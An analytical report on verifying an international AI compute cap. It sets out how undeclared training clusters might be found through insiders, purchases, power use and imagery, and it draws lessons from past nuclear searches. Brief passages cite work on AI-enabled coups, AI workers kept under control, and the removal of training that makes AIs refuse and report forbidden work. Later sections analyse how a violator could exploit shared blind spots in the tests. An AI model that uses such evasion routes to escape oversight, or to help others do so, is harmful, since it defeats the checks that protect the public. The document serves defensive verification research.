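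Compartmentalization limits each worker to the facts needed for one task. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers. If each had a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, the expected number of leaks would be about 129 a year. Soviet spies infiltrated the project, but the American public didn't learn of the bomb until August 1945. If only 50 of a cluster's 500 workers know that it is undeclared, the table's 22% is a better estimate of the chance of a leak than its 92%.

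### Whistleblowers and interviews

A formal whistleblower programme would aim to make insiders more willing to report violations and better able to recognise them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that such programmes are common in business regulation. In 2023, whistleblowers contributed to roughly $2 billion or more in fines from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10% to 30% of the money.

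An employee of a company that breaks a compute cap can report it to the government. If the government runs the cluster, it may film its staff and control their computers, which the usual tools for anonymous communication don't protect against. The proposed solution is a treaty that requires states to periodically send relevant employees to a nearby office that the verifiers guard. Everyone would stay equally long, so that the length of a visit couldn't reveal an informant. Sending all employees would be impractical at the largest companies, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000.

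At the office, employees could compare the state's declarations with what they know from their own work. This would partly overcome compartmentalization, because a builder may know about a data hall without knowing that the state hasn't declared it. Both sides would supervise each employee's use of a computer, which would be placed so that neither supervisor could see the screen. Verifiers could offer rewards or asylum to people who report violations. Rewards might tempt people to invent violations, but paying only after independent confirmation would reduce that risk.

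A state is unlikely to put the staff of a secret cluster on the list of visitors. Verifiers could compare the list with publications and social media, and test whether visitors have the knowledge their stated jobs require. Any impostors could also report the deception. These checks should work best if the project borrows its engineers from known companies, and would reveal less about people with no public record.

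Interviews can also expose a violation that no employee intends to reveal. Verifiers could ask several employees the same questions and look for contradictions. To protect trade secrets, the parties would agree on the scope of the questions in advance. People who have agreed on a false story may struggle to tell it convincingly. Better lie detectors would help, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* does not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

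The same report calls the effectiveness of both methods unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the project, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A state could limit it to a small group that it vets and watches. The main advantage is speed, since neither method needs new hardware. Scher and Thiergart think verifiers could have such human sources in place in less than a year.

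Hiding a data centre from other detection methods can also increase the number of insiders. For example, an owner who wants to put one under water might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centres. Building underground avoids this, but it probably still costs more and involves more people than an ordinary building.

### When AI does the engineering

If AI systems do the engineers' work, fewer people need to know about an undeclared cluster. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group could use advanced AI to develop weapons without human workers who might report it. The paper is about the seizure of political power, but its argument applies equally to secret training. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson calls it "surprisingly plausible" that a tiny group, possibly one person, could control how AI is built and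 used.

The essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* imagines an AI company where a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers. These workers can't leave the building, and the company can record everything they write and erase their memories. Similar controls on people would be expensive and slow their work. AI could also monitor the remaining human staff, so automation might lower both n and p.

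The essay concedes that the project would still need enormous amounts of computing power, energy and money, and that foreign intelligence services might discover it anyway. The author also doubts that the public would believe an employee who raised the alarm. After one reader replied that whistleblowers would need proof, such as logs, research results or internal correspondence, the author became somewhat more optimistic that they could make a credible case. Proof should be easier to obtain for a hidden cluster than for a secret advance in AI, because inspectors can visit a building.

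Automation replaces engineers sooner than builders. Suppose 300 of a project's 500 insiders are engineers, and AI replaces all but ten of those engineers. If each insider has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of a leak within five years falls from 92% to 65%. The true fall could be larger, because the remaining builders and suppliers may not know what the site is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects people to remain as leaders, construction and maintenance staff, and perhaps overseers of the AI. It also suggests requiring developers to train AIs that do engineering work to refuse and report forbidden work. A violator could remove this training, but the person who did so could report it.

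Each remaining insider may become more valuable to investigators. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that human sources will matter more because AI will flood the world with disinformation and noise.

### Orders and payments

Purchases leave records with people outside the project. The quantities below are rough estimates for the larger cluster in the worked example, which has 29,000 H100s. They assume eight chips per server, 2.5 MW transformers and 1.5 MW chillers. The estimate for optical modules, which convert electrical signals into light for the fibres between servers, assumes one network port per chip and three layers of switches.

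| Order | Approximate quantity | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 3,600 | Cloud companies, laboratories |
| Optical modules | Up to 174,000 | Telephone and cloud companies |
| Transformers | 20 | Factories, hospitals, utilities |
| Chillers | 25 | Hotels, hospitals, factories |

Orders for transformers and chillers are weak evidence of a buyer's purpose. They are useful mainly as early warning, because a builder usually places them well before the servers arrive. Optical modules are more distinctive, since few businesses outside telecommunications and computing need hundreds of thousands of them. All four orders going to one address would be strong evidence of a large computing site, though not of an illegal one. The smaller cluster, with 290 H100s, needs only about 37 servers and a single transformer, which any medium-sized company might buy.

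These records are hard to bring together because each seller sees only its own order, and the sellers may be in different countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking suppliers to disclose documents privately, since data centres contain many specialised parts besides chips. A treaty body could match these disclosures by delivery address. Like chip counts, this method would reveal least about a state that makes its own equipment.

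Shell companies, which do little or no business of their own, make matching harder, and the smuggling cases involved several. But a new company with no customers looks suspicious if it orders hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment, and its bank may ask where the money comes from. The larger cluster's chips would cost about $900 million, so even if several shell companies split the purchase, each would have to explain large payments. The $9 million for the smaller cluster would attract much less attention.

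Auditors could also check whether an organisation's income and spending add up. Documents can be forged, but each forger is another potential whistleblower. Auditors could then check whether a stated purpose makes commercial sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an AI company that claims to spend $1 billion on computing for weather simulations. These checks are much less effective against governments, which can pay from secret budgets through banks they control.

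### What public tenders reveal

Even military organisations sometimes publish what they want to buy. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick analysed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military had published over three years. In hundreds of them, the military sought advanced US-designed AI hardware.

In May 2025, a military research laboratory asked for 16 restricted H100s to help model electromagnetic and infrared signals. Another request, two months later, was for a server with Nvidia H20s for simulations. A July 2024 tender was for supercomputer time from a supplier able to provide V100 or A100 chips, so the military would have used chips that somebody else owned.

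Open records can be very detailed. The laboratory's 16 chips are the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone hold without declaring them. The larger cluster's total is about 1,800 times that. But a tender shows only what a buyer wanted, and the chips may never have arrived. McFaul and Bresnick say that their documents can't show how widely the Chinese military uses US chips. Many of the documents also require domestic technology.

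The tenders reveal even less about large clusters. If the military had requested 16 H100s in each of 500 tenders and received them all, it would have obtained 8,000 chips, little more than a quarter of what the larger cluster needs. The military published these requests when no compute cap was in force. A government that wanted to hide a cluster could buy chips without a public tender, so a lack of tenders is weak evidence that no cluster exists.

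### Experts who disappear from view

Outsiders may also notice a secret project because known experts stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried articles on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A verifier could look for similar gaps in AI research, and for specialists who leave their jobs, stop attending conferences and have no visible new employer.

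Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, of which only two include monitoring where researchers work and five include whistleblower protection. One problem with such monitoring is that many researchers change jobs for innocent reasons. If 10% of Gemini's 1,254 listed contributors changed jobs each year, investigators would have about 125 people to trace from that project alone. Companies also keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons, so a halt in publishing is less unusual than it was among physicists in 1942.

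Monitoring is more practical for small specialities. If a treaty required chips to carry locks against forbidden use, a violator might need hardware security researchers to defeat them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* quotes one academic who estimates that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students, and another who estimates that Europe has at least 200. Verifiers could plausibly get to know most of them and offer them a safe way to report being approached.

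## How earlier searches for hidden facilities turned out

The best evidence of how reliable searches for undeclared AI clusters would be comes from searches for other hidden facilities, because nobody has yet had to look for a cluster that breaks a compute cap. Governments have hidden nuclear plants and a biological weapons programme from foreign searchers, and cryptocurrency miners have hidden large amounts of computing hardware. In several of these cases, searchers noticed something suspicious years before they knew what it was.

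### Iraq's enrichment plants before 1991

Natural uranium has to be enriched for use in a bomb, which means raising its share of the rare, lighter form uranium-235. In 1982 Iraq began to explore a method from the American bomb project of the 1940s. It uses a strong magnet to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve. The method needs a lot of electricity, and Western experts overlooked it because they thought it was unpromising.

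Davis and Kay, who inspected Iraqi sites after the 1991 Gulf War, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the whole weapons effort cost $5 billion to $10 billion and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. The main plant, at Tarmiya, was meant to hold 70 magnetic separators, enough to make material for one or two bombs a year, but only eight were running when the war began. It had a 175 MW substation, more than four times the demand of the larger cluster in the worked example.

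During the Gulf War, analysts thought Tarmiya, in Iraq, might be a missile or centrifuge plant. An American plane returning from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. This convinced the Americans that the site was important, but they still didn't know what it was for. The first UN inspectors ruled out missiles and centrifuges. During their visit, a defector left Iraq and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge magnetic separation project. His account made the evidence much easier to piece together.

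The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraq developed separators at the same site. Its inspectors checked declared nuclear material and did not search every building. The agency had the power to demand special inspections but had never used it, and no government had asked it to in Iraq. Iraq's purchases attracted little attention because the separators used ordinary equipment that no export rule covered.

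Even after the war, inspectors needed quick access. On 23 June 1991 they photographed boxed equipment through the fence of a military site, but Iraqi officials kept them out. When they got in three days later, the site was empty. On 28 June they arrived at another site without warning and photographed about 100 trucks leaving with the equipment.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran chose gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas and need far less power than magnetic separators. An exile group publicly revealed Iran's first secret centrifuge plant, at Natanz, in August 2002. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) argues that American intelligence already knew about it. The article quotes a December 2002 trade report, according to which analysts had been growing more certain about the site for about a year, based on satellite images and purchasing data, and had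 given the IAEA the coordinates about six months earlier. Satellites could photograph the two enormous pits Iran had dug for the underground halls. The United States also had an informant inside the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, which supplied Iran.

Inspectors at Natanz would have noticed an attempt to make bomb material there, so Western intelligence services expected Iran to build another plant in secret. They searched for several years and found one inside a mountain near Qom, according to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). The plant, now known as Fordow, had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which was too few to supply a power station but enough for a bomb or two a year. Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* reports that analysts were trying to find out what some missiles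 were protecting when satellite images began to show digging in the mountainside. Qom was then only one of several suspect sites.

Nobody outside Iran knew for certain when construction of the Fordow enrichment plant had started. Iran said 2007 and the United States said 2006, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, by Albright, Pabian and Stricker, concludes from these documents that construction began as early as 2002. Construction may therefore have been under way for up to seven years before the plant was publicly disclosed in September 2009.

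Analysts watched the mountain for much of that time without knowing what was inside. Inter Press Service's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009) says a classified American estimate from 2007 mentioned no evidence of a second enrichment site, although the tunnels at Qom were already under constant surveillance. Analysts didn't see construction that fitted an enrichment plant until early 2009. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* also says a definitive judgement took time. Albright and his co-authors think Western intelligence didn't learn of the plant's original purpose, making weapon-grade uranium for a planned set of bombs, until Israel obtained the archive.

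### The Syrian reactor

The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes a search that narrowed over six years. Information from 2001 pointed to contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists. By 2003 analysts judged that the contacts probably involved nuclear work, and in 2005 they learned of a joint project in one region of eastern Syria. They searched images of the region and found a large, isolated building near the Euphrates at Al Kibar.

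The Syrian building was already complete on the outside. It had no visible cooling system, large power supply or heavy ventilation, and Syria had added a false roof and thin outer walls to disguise its shape. In spring 2007, American intelligence obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts with satellite images and concluded that it was a nuclear reactor. Construction had probably begun in 2001. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007, shortly before it could start operating.

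A foreign partner's report first identified the reactor, but Michael Hayden, the CIA's director at the time, later said his analysts would soon have identified it without that report. He thought the large cooling pipes that Syria laid to the river in spring 2007 would have left little doubt. Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) questions his account because it flatters the agency. Even if Hayden was right, the pipes appeared only months before the reactor was ready. Cooling equipment at a data centre can be a similarly late clue, especially when the owner moves into an existing building.

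### The false alarm over Iraq

In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Much of the case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which most agencies believed were for centrifuges. UN inspectors had been absent since 1998. Newswise's *How Close Is Iraq to Getting the Bomb* (2002) cites one watchdog group as saying that Iraq had never surrendered two finished bomb designs, which came to light only when defectors described them.

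The earlier failure made the suspicion more credible, since analysts who had missed one secret programme could easily read gaps in their knowledge as signs of another. In 1992 Davis and Kay worried that Iraq had a hidden centrifuge plant, because the materials it admitted importing were more advanced than the centrifuges it had handed over.

The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no active nuclear programme. The tubes were for artillery rockets. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball had also told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and later admitted he had made them up. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and cost the United States about $800 billion. Hidden weapons were the main public justification for the invasion, though not the only reason for it.

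A false lead does much less harm if inspectors can check it and governments accept the result. In early 1992, the IAEA's tenth mission to Iraq went to a site where informants or analysts suspected an underground reactor. The team searched the site and the surrounding area and found no reactor, according to the United Nations. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded anyway.

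Overestimates on this scale seem to be rare. In a comparison of past intelligence assessments described by Good Authority, Iraq in 2003 was a major exception, and American intelligence more typically underestimated foreign nuclear programmes. That record would support a fairly sensitive alarm, provided that it leads first to an inspection rather than directly to punishment.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

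The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time. The treaty bans the development and production of such weapons but has no inspection system. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production plants under civilian cover, many of them in a nominally pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat.

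Outsiders had some warning of the Soviet programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested to Moscow six or seven times, but Soviet officials denied everything. The Reagan administration also accused Moscow of making weapons from fungal toxins, which the Soviet programme did not produce, according to a presentation published by the University of Maryland (2013). American officials were right that a secret programme existed, but they were wrong about some of what it produced and greatly misjudged its size.

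Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the defection to March, while the Maryland presentation gives October. Pasechnik described a Soviet biological weapons programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then, the programme had violated the purpose of the Biological Weapons Convention for about 17 years. The United States and Britain confronted Moscow in May 1990, and foreign specialists first visited some of the sites in 1991. Another defector, Biopreparat's deputy director Ken Alibek, provided more detail in 1992.

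Soviet officials strictly compartmentalised their biological weapons programme. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 employees, only 30 people were cleared to know about the offensive work. The others were told that the institute did civilian or defensive research. Zilinskas says the programme was classified even more highly than the nuclear one because the Biological Weapons Convention made it illegal.

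These figures allow a rough test of the leak model in the previous section. If each of 50 institutes had 30 fully informed people, one defection in 17 years implies:

1 / (50 × 30 × 17) = 0.004% per person per year

This rate lies between those Grimes derived from PRISM and the FBI laboratory. It would give a project with 500 informed people a 9% chance of a leak within five years. The true rate may have been lower because more people may have known the secret. A senior Soviet scientist later said that anyone at the institutes could have guessed the purpose. The estimate rests on only one informative defection, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. But it suggests that a closed, authoritarian state can keep a very large secret for much longer than a training run lasts.

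### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that make enormous numbers of guesses and earn payment for correct ones. Their chips can't train AI models, but the buildings need similar amounts of power and cooling. In June 2021 China banned the industry. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives China's share of the world's mining power in the following months:

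| Month | China's reported share |
|---|---|
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

The September figure suggests that the crackdown had not worked, although PC Gamer's *China's illegal bitcoin miners go off-grid* called the zero "proof positive" that it had. The figure corresponds to 30 billion billion guesses a second. If the machines used 50 joules per trillion guesses, a plausible average for the time, they drew about 1.5 gigawatts, as much as 40 of the 38 MW clusters.

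*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) found that China's share had already been declining before the crackdown. Miners could hardly have rebuilt more than a gigawatt of capacity in a single month, and Cambridge thinks many of them had probably never stopped. Miners usually work in pools, which combine their computing power and share the income. A few pools give Cambridge location data based on where each miner's connection seems to come from, so a miner who connects through a server in another country appears to be in that country. After the ban, many Chinese miners probably used foreign servers to hide their location, then became confident enough to use Chinese ones again.

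The same bias inflates other countries' shares. Germany and Ireland together made up 5% of reported mining, although Cambridge knew of no meaningful mining in either. Cambridge considers the problem moderate in normal times, because a distant server slows the connection and costs the miner money. The bias is worst just after a ban, when governments most want to know whether the ban is working. The data also leave out miners in other pools, who may behave differently.

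For the same reason, the fall in Iran's share from 3.1% in August 2021 to 0.1% in January 2022 is hard to interpret. Miners may have stopped, moved abroad or changed their connections. An AI cluster would be even harder to count this way, since it doesn't have to report to a pool to be useful.

Malaysia has found many illegal cryptocurrency miners through the electricity they steal. The energy ministry reported nearly 14,000 such premises and about $1.1 billion in losses between 2020 and August 2025. That is around $80,000 per site, enough to buy 90 kilowatts for a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Police also fly drones with thermal cameras over shops and houses, looking for unexpected heat. These sites are much smaller than even the 0.4 MW cluster, so local searches can find small computing sites. But theft creates a gap between the electricity supplied to an area and the electricity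 billed there, so comparing the two would not reveal a cluster whose owner pays for power.

### Delays and sources compared

The delays in the table run from the start of the activity until outsiders recognised its purpose, except in the Soviet case, where the delay runs from the signing of the treaty.

| Case | Size | Delay | Main sources | What searchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | 27,000 staff | About 9 years | War, inspectors, a defector | The enrichment method and the main plant's purpose |
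| Natanz | 8,000 centrifuges by 2009 | Unclear; found during construction | Images, purchasing data, probably an informant | Public record too thin to judge |
| Fordow | 3,000 centrifuges planned | 5 to 7 years | Images, long surveillance | Its original role, until 2018 |
| Al Kibar | One reactor | About 6 years | Human sources, images | The building's purpose until 2007 |
| Soviet biological weapons | More than 50 facilities | About 17 years | Defectors | About nine-tenths of the programme |
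| Chinese Bitcoin mining | 22% of the world's mining power | About 11 months after the ban | Mining-pool data | Probably most of it in July and August 2021 |
| Iraq in 2002–03 | No active programme | False alarm | Purchases, defectors | That the programme had ended |

Human sources contributed to most of the successful discoveries and also to the worst false alarm. Investigators were able to check both the accurate and the false reports against other evidence. Satellite images confirmed the photographs from Al Kibar. In February 2003, UN inspectors visited a site that Curveball had described and found no evidence of mobile laboratories, but the US-led coalition still invaded Iraq the next month.

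### What carries over to AI clusters

Radioactive traces did not provide the first lead in any of the accounts above, so the lack of radioactive material at AI clusters is less of a handicap for searchers than it seems. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, a 2016 review, found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system to detect secret nuclear work from its traces in the environment. Such traces are more useful to inspectors who have already reached a site. At an AI cluster, inspectors could look for the chips, but a few days' delay might be enough for the owner to remove them, as Iraq did with its equipment.

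A more serious difference is that an undeclared cluster may look exactly like an ordinary data centre, because it differs from one only in its chips and its work. Analysts asked whether Al Kibar could be a power station or a water treatment plant, but neither explanation fitted. The research described by Good Authority also found that agencies judged larger and more complex nuclear programmes less accurately, and mischaracterised countries with nuclear power more often. If the same holds for AI, the United States and China would be the hardest to assess because they have the largest AI industries.

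High power demand helps searchers. Even if Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges had used 200 watts each, they would have needed only 0.6 MW, little more than the smaller cluster. The larger cluster needs 38 MW. But Tarmiya had a power supply several times that size, and analysts still did not recognise the site's purpose.

AI chips are also easier to trace than the ordinary industrial parts that Iraq used. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could attribute about 78% of the world's AI chips to a named company. The rest belonged to Chinese owners, smaller firms or unidentified owners. Investigators had no comparable list for Iraq's magnets and transformers. This advantage disappears if the hidden chips come from a factory that inspectors don't know about.

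The delays in finding nuclear sites look less serious compared with the time the sites took to build. Western intelligence recognised Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar before any of them began operating. But a new data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, and the larger cluster could then finish its training run in 100 days. A delay of five to seven years, as at Fordow, would be far too long. A search for AI clusters would have to be several times faster than the nuclear searches, or begin by looking at purchases and construction plans.

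Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe how major improvements in nuclear detection came after crises. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA broader inspection rights in countries that accept it. A compute cap could include the right to visit undeclared sites from the start. Inspectors would still have to use that right. Before the Gulf War, the IAEA could demand special inspections but never did.

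### Sites that nobody found

The record contains only hidden sites that someone eventually discovered. Nobody knows how many others there were, so the record can't be used to calculate a detection probability. Allison and Herzog say that inspections and national intelligence kept the odds of undetected nuclear proliferation low for much of the period after the Cold War. That is plausible, since a nuclear arsenal is hard to hide forever, but a list of discoveries can't prove it. Discovery may also come late. The CIA missed Israel's nuclear site at Dimona during its early years, and other countries' services did worse, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*.

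The missing cases also make the average delay look too short. Suppose that hidden sites take ten years to find on average, with the same chance of discovery at every moment. Ten years after a group of such sites begins work, searchers will have found 63% of them. If D is the true average delay and T the time since the sites began, the average delay among those already found is:

D − T / (e^(T/D) − 1) = 10 − 10 / (e − 1) = 4.2 years

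A study of only the discovered sites would overestimate the speed of searches by more than a factor of two. The direction of this error is clear, but the nuclear cases are too few and too different to correct for it.

Luck also distorts the record. Inspectors could search Iraq freely only because it had lost a war, and Pasechnik might never have defected. Without the defeat and the defection, both programmes could have remained hidden for longer, however good the satellites were. Inspectors enforcing a treaty can't count on a war or a well-placed defector during a particular 100-day training run.

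Secrecy, on the other hand, could make the public record understate how often intelligence agencies find hidden sites. The United States watched Qom for years before revealing it, and agencies may know of other sites that they have never disclosed. Monitoring might also have succeeded by leading a government to abandon a secret project for fear of being caught, which would leave no discovery to count.

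Another approach is to estimate the largest hidden programme that might escape detection. The National Academies have done this very roughly for undeclared nuclear weapons stockpiles and production efforts. For a compute cap, the equivalent is the largest number of chips that could stay hidden for the length of a training run.

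## How reliable the signs are together

No single sign can both find an undeclared cluster and prove what it is, so searchers have to combine signs. Electricity records and images can't identify the chips, a chip count doesn't show where the chips are, and an informant may be lying. The benefit of combining signs depends on how often each one raises false alarms and whether they fail in the same cases.

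### A search of 5,000 sites

Suppose a country has 5,000 buildings that could house an undeclared cluster, and searchers think there is a 50% chance that one of them does. Their test detects a cluster 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of buildings without one. These rates are optimistic, because no published study has shown any method for finding unknown sites to be that good.

The test wrongly flags about 50 innocent buildings. It would probably flag a real cluster too, but since there is only a 50% chance that one exists, the expected number of correct flags is 0.45. The chance that a flagged site is real is therefore:

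0.45 / (0.45 + 50) = 0.9%

If a second test is as good as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, a building flagged by both has about a 45% chance of containing an undeclared cluster, compared with about 0.9% after one flag. Before any test, the odds for a particular building are about 1 to 10,000. Each flag multiplies those odds by the detection probability divided by the false-alarm rate, a ratio of 90 here, so the first flag raises them to 0.009 to 1 and the second to 0.81 to 1. The second test also reduces the number of false alarms from 50 to an average of 0.5.

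The price is a higher chance of missing the cluster. Both tests would flag it only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so there is a 19% chance that it escapes. If searchers find nothing, the probability that the country is hiding a cluster falls from 50% to 16%:

0.5 × 0.19 / (0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5) = 16%

Searchers could instead visit every building that either test flags. They would miss far fewer clusters but make about 200 times as many fruitless visits. The last column of the table assumes that a visit always shows whether a building contains a cluster.

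| Inspectors visit if | Detection probability | False alarms | Chance a flagged site is real | Chance of a hidden cluster if visits find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single test flags the site | 90% | 50 | 0.9% | 9% |
| Both tests flag it | 81% | 0.5 | 45% | 16% |
| Either test flags it | 99% | 100 | 0.5% | 1% |

The best rule depends on how much trouble a visit causes. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, which let verifiers demand access to a suspect site. If such visits were routine, a hundred of them would be worth making for near certainty, but if each one caused a diplomatic dispute, verifiers would probably wait for a second flag.

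The number of candidate sites matters as much as the quality of the tests. With the same 50% prior, the chance that a flagged site is real would be:

| Candidate sites | After one flag | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.9% | 45% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 4% | 78% |

A low compute cap puts searchers closer to the bottom row, because a few hundred chips fit into almost any commercial building. Far fewer sites could hold a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, and declarations shorten the list of candidate sites further.

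### When tests share a blind spot

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the two tests are independent. Suppose that one in ten hidden clusters can't be detected by either test, perhaps because it is inside a power station, and that both tests detect all the others. Each test still detects 90% of hidden clusters, but using both detects no more than using one. Visiting every site that either test flags would then leave a 9% chance that a hidden cluster remains, compared with 1% if the tests were independent. Adding more tests that miss the same clusters would not lower the 9%.

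In general, if a hidden cluster has a chance s of escaping every test, a fruitless search lowers a 50% prior only to:

s / (1 + s)

If s is 50%, the result is 33% no matter how many tests the searchers run. They also can't treat s as a fixed property of buildings, because a violator who knows how the search works has a strong reason to choose a site that it covers badly. The share of real violations in the blind spot could therefore be much larger than the share of suitable buildings there.

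Tests can share false alarms too. Suppose that 25 of the 5,000 buildings are ordinary data centres that both tests always flag. The chance that a site flagged by both tests is real then drops from 45% to less than 2%. This is a realistic problem for power records and satellite images, because both respond to a data centre's size and cooling. When they agree, searchers can be more confident that they have found a data centre, but the agreement adds little evidence that it breaks the cap.

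The signs fail in predictable groups. When an owner splits a cluster among many sites, each site has less power demand, waste heat and cooling equipment. Utility files, customs data, bank records and whistleblower programmes become less useful when the government that controls them is the violator. A satellite image and a gap in the chip count are therefore a better pair of tests than a satellite image and an electricity bill, because splitting the cluster doesn't affect the chip count. A state that made its own chips and spread them over small sites could still evade both tests.

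### How the signs change with size

The ratings below are judgements based on the published evidence, not measured probabilities. They assume H100s at one site (except in the row on network traffic) and a private owner whose government cooperates with the search. "Good" means that a well-funded search would probably notice the cluster within two years, "fair" that it might, and "poor" that it probably would not. The last column shows how foreign searchers would fare if the government owned the cluster.

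| Sign | Hundreds of chips | Thousands | Tens of thousands | Hundreds of thousands | If the state is the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | Poor | Poor | Good | Good | Utility records probably unavailable; power lines still visible |
| Satellite and aerial images | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Satellites still work; flights need permission |
| Missing chips | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor if the state makes its own |
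| Traffic between sites | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Insiders | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weaker, because of vetting and fear |
| Purchases and payments | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Poor for secret budgets and domestic suppliers |

Combining signs helps most with clusters of tens of thousands of chips, where several signs are useful and they come from different groups. It helps much less with clusters of hundreds of chips, such as the 290 H100s needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP. If five independent signs each had a 5% chance of revealing such a cluster, the chance that at least one did would be 23%, and the searchers would have to sort through false alarms from all five.

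The best evidence of a cluster of thousands of chips comes from people and sellers. Searching for one would resemble a tax investigation more than satellite surveillance, and would require the government's help.

These columns will also shift as hardware improves. If energy efficiency keeps rising by 40% a year, chips six years newer than the H100 will use about 0.17 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The 29,000 H100-equivalents needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would then draw 5 MW, less than the 10 MW at which published image searches start to fail. A chip count would still be short by the same number of H100-equivalents.

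### How much China could divert

Few researchers have estimated how much compute a state could hide. One estimate accompanies *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed stories about the future of AI to test policies. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their agreement, Plan A, makes all AI research public and delays superintelligence until 2040.

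A supplement to the scenario estimates how many chips China could divert before the agreement took effect. It assumes that China starts a year in advance and is competent at diverting them, and that the United States is equally competent at carrying out the plan's policies. According to a passage quoted by one reader, China could under these conditions acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That range is the team's 80% interval, and the median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

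In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million of these, with a median of 1.5 million (0.75%). Even the low end would be enough for about seven clusters of 29,000 H100-equivalents each.

Recent smuggling suggests that the AI Futures Project's interval depends heavily on good enforcement. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China in 2025, about 2.4% of the world's stock at the end of that year. That is above the interval's upper limit of 1.4%, even without counting chips that China makes itself. The two figures measure different things, since smuggled chips went to many buyers and investigators exposed some of the deals. But 1.4% would probably be too low an upper limit if the United States enforced its rules no better in the year before an agreement than it did in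 2025.

The median of 1.5 million counts chips that China could divert, without allowing for the chance that searchers might find them once they were running. In the part of the scenario where China runs a secret project, the project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In the online discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project argues that this is a small threat because the rest of the world has so much more computing power. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research and development, which is 200 times what the secret project has.

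*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of open questions by one of the scenario's co-authors, gives the rule behind this reasoning. The team's best guess is that a developer with a tenth of the computing power would take six times as long to get through the period when AI rapidly improves AI, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If each further tenfold reduction had the same effect, a 200-fold disadvantage would make the secret project about 60 times slower, with an interval of 18 to 120 times.

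The scenario's secret project is faster than that. One reader calculated that it would reach superintelligence around 2044, about 14 years after the pause begins, whereas an unrestrained race would get there in 2031. The project may be faster partly because it can read everyone else's published research. Larsen attributes most of the rule's uncertainty to disagreement about how fast software improves, which also makes it hard to predict how large a cluster must be to be dangerous.

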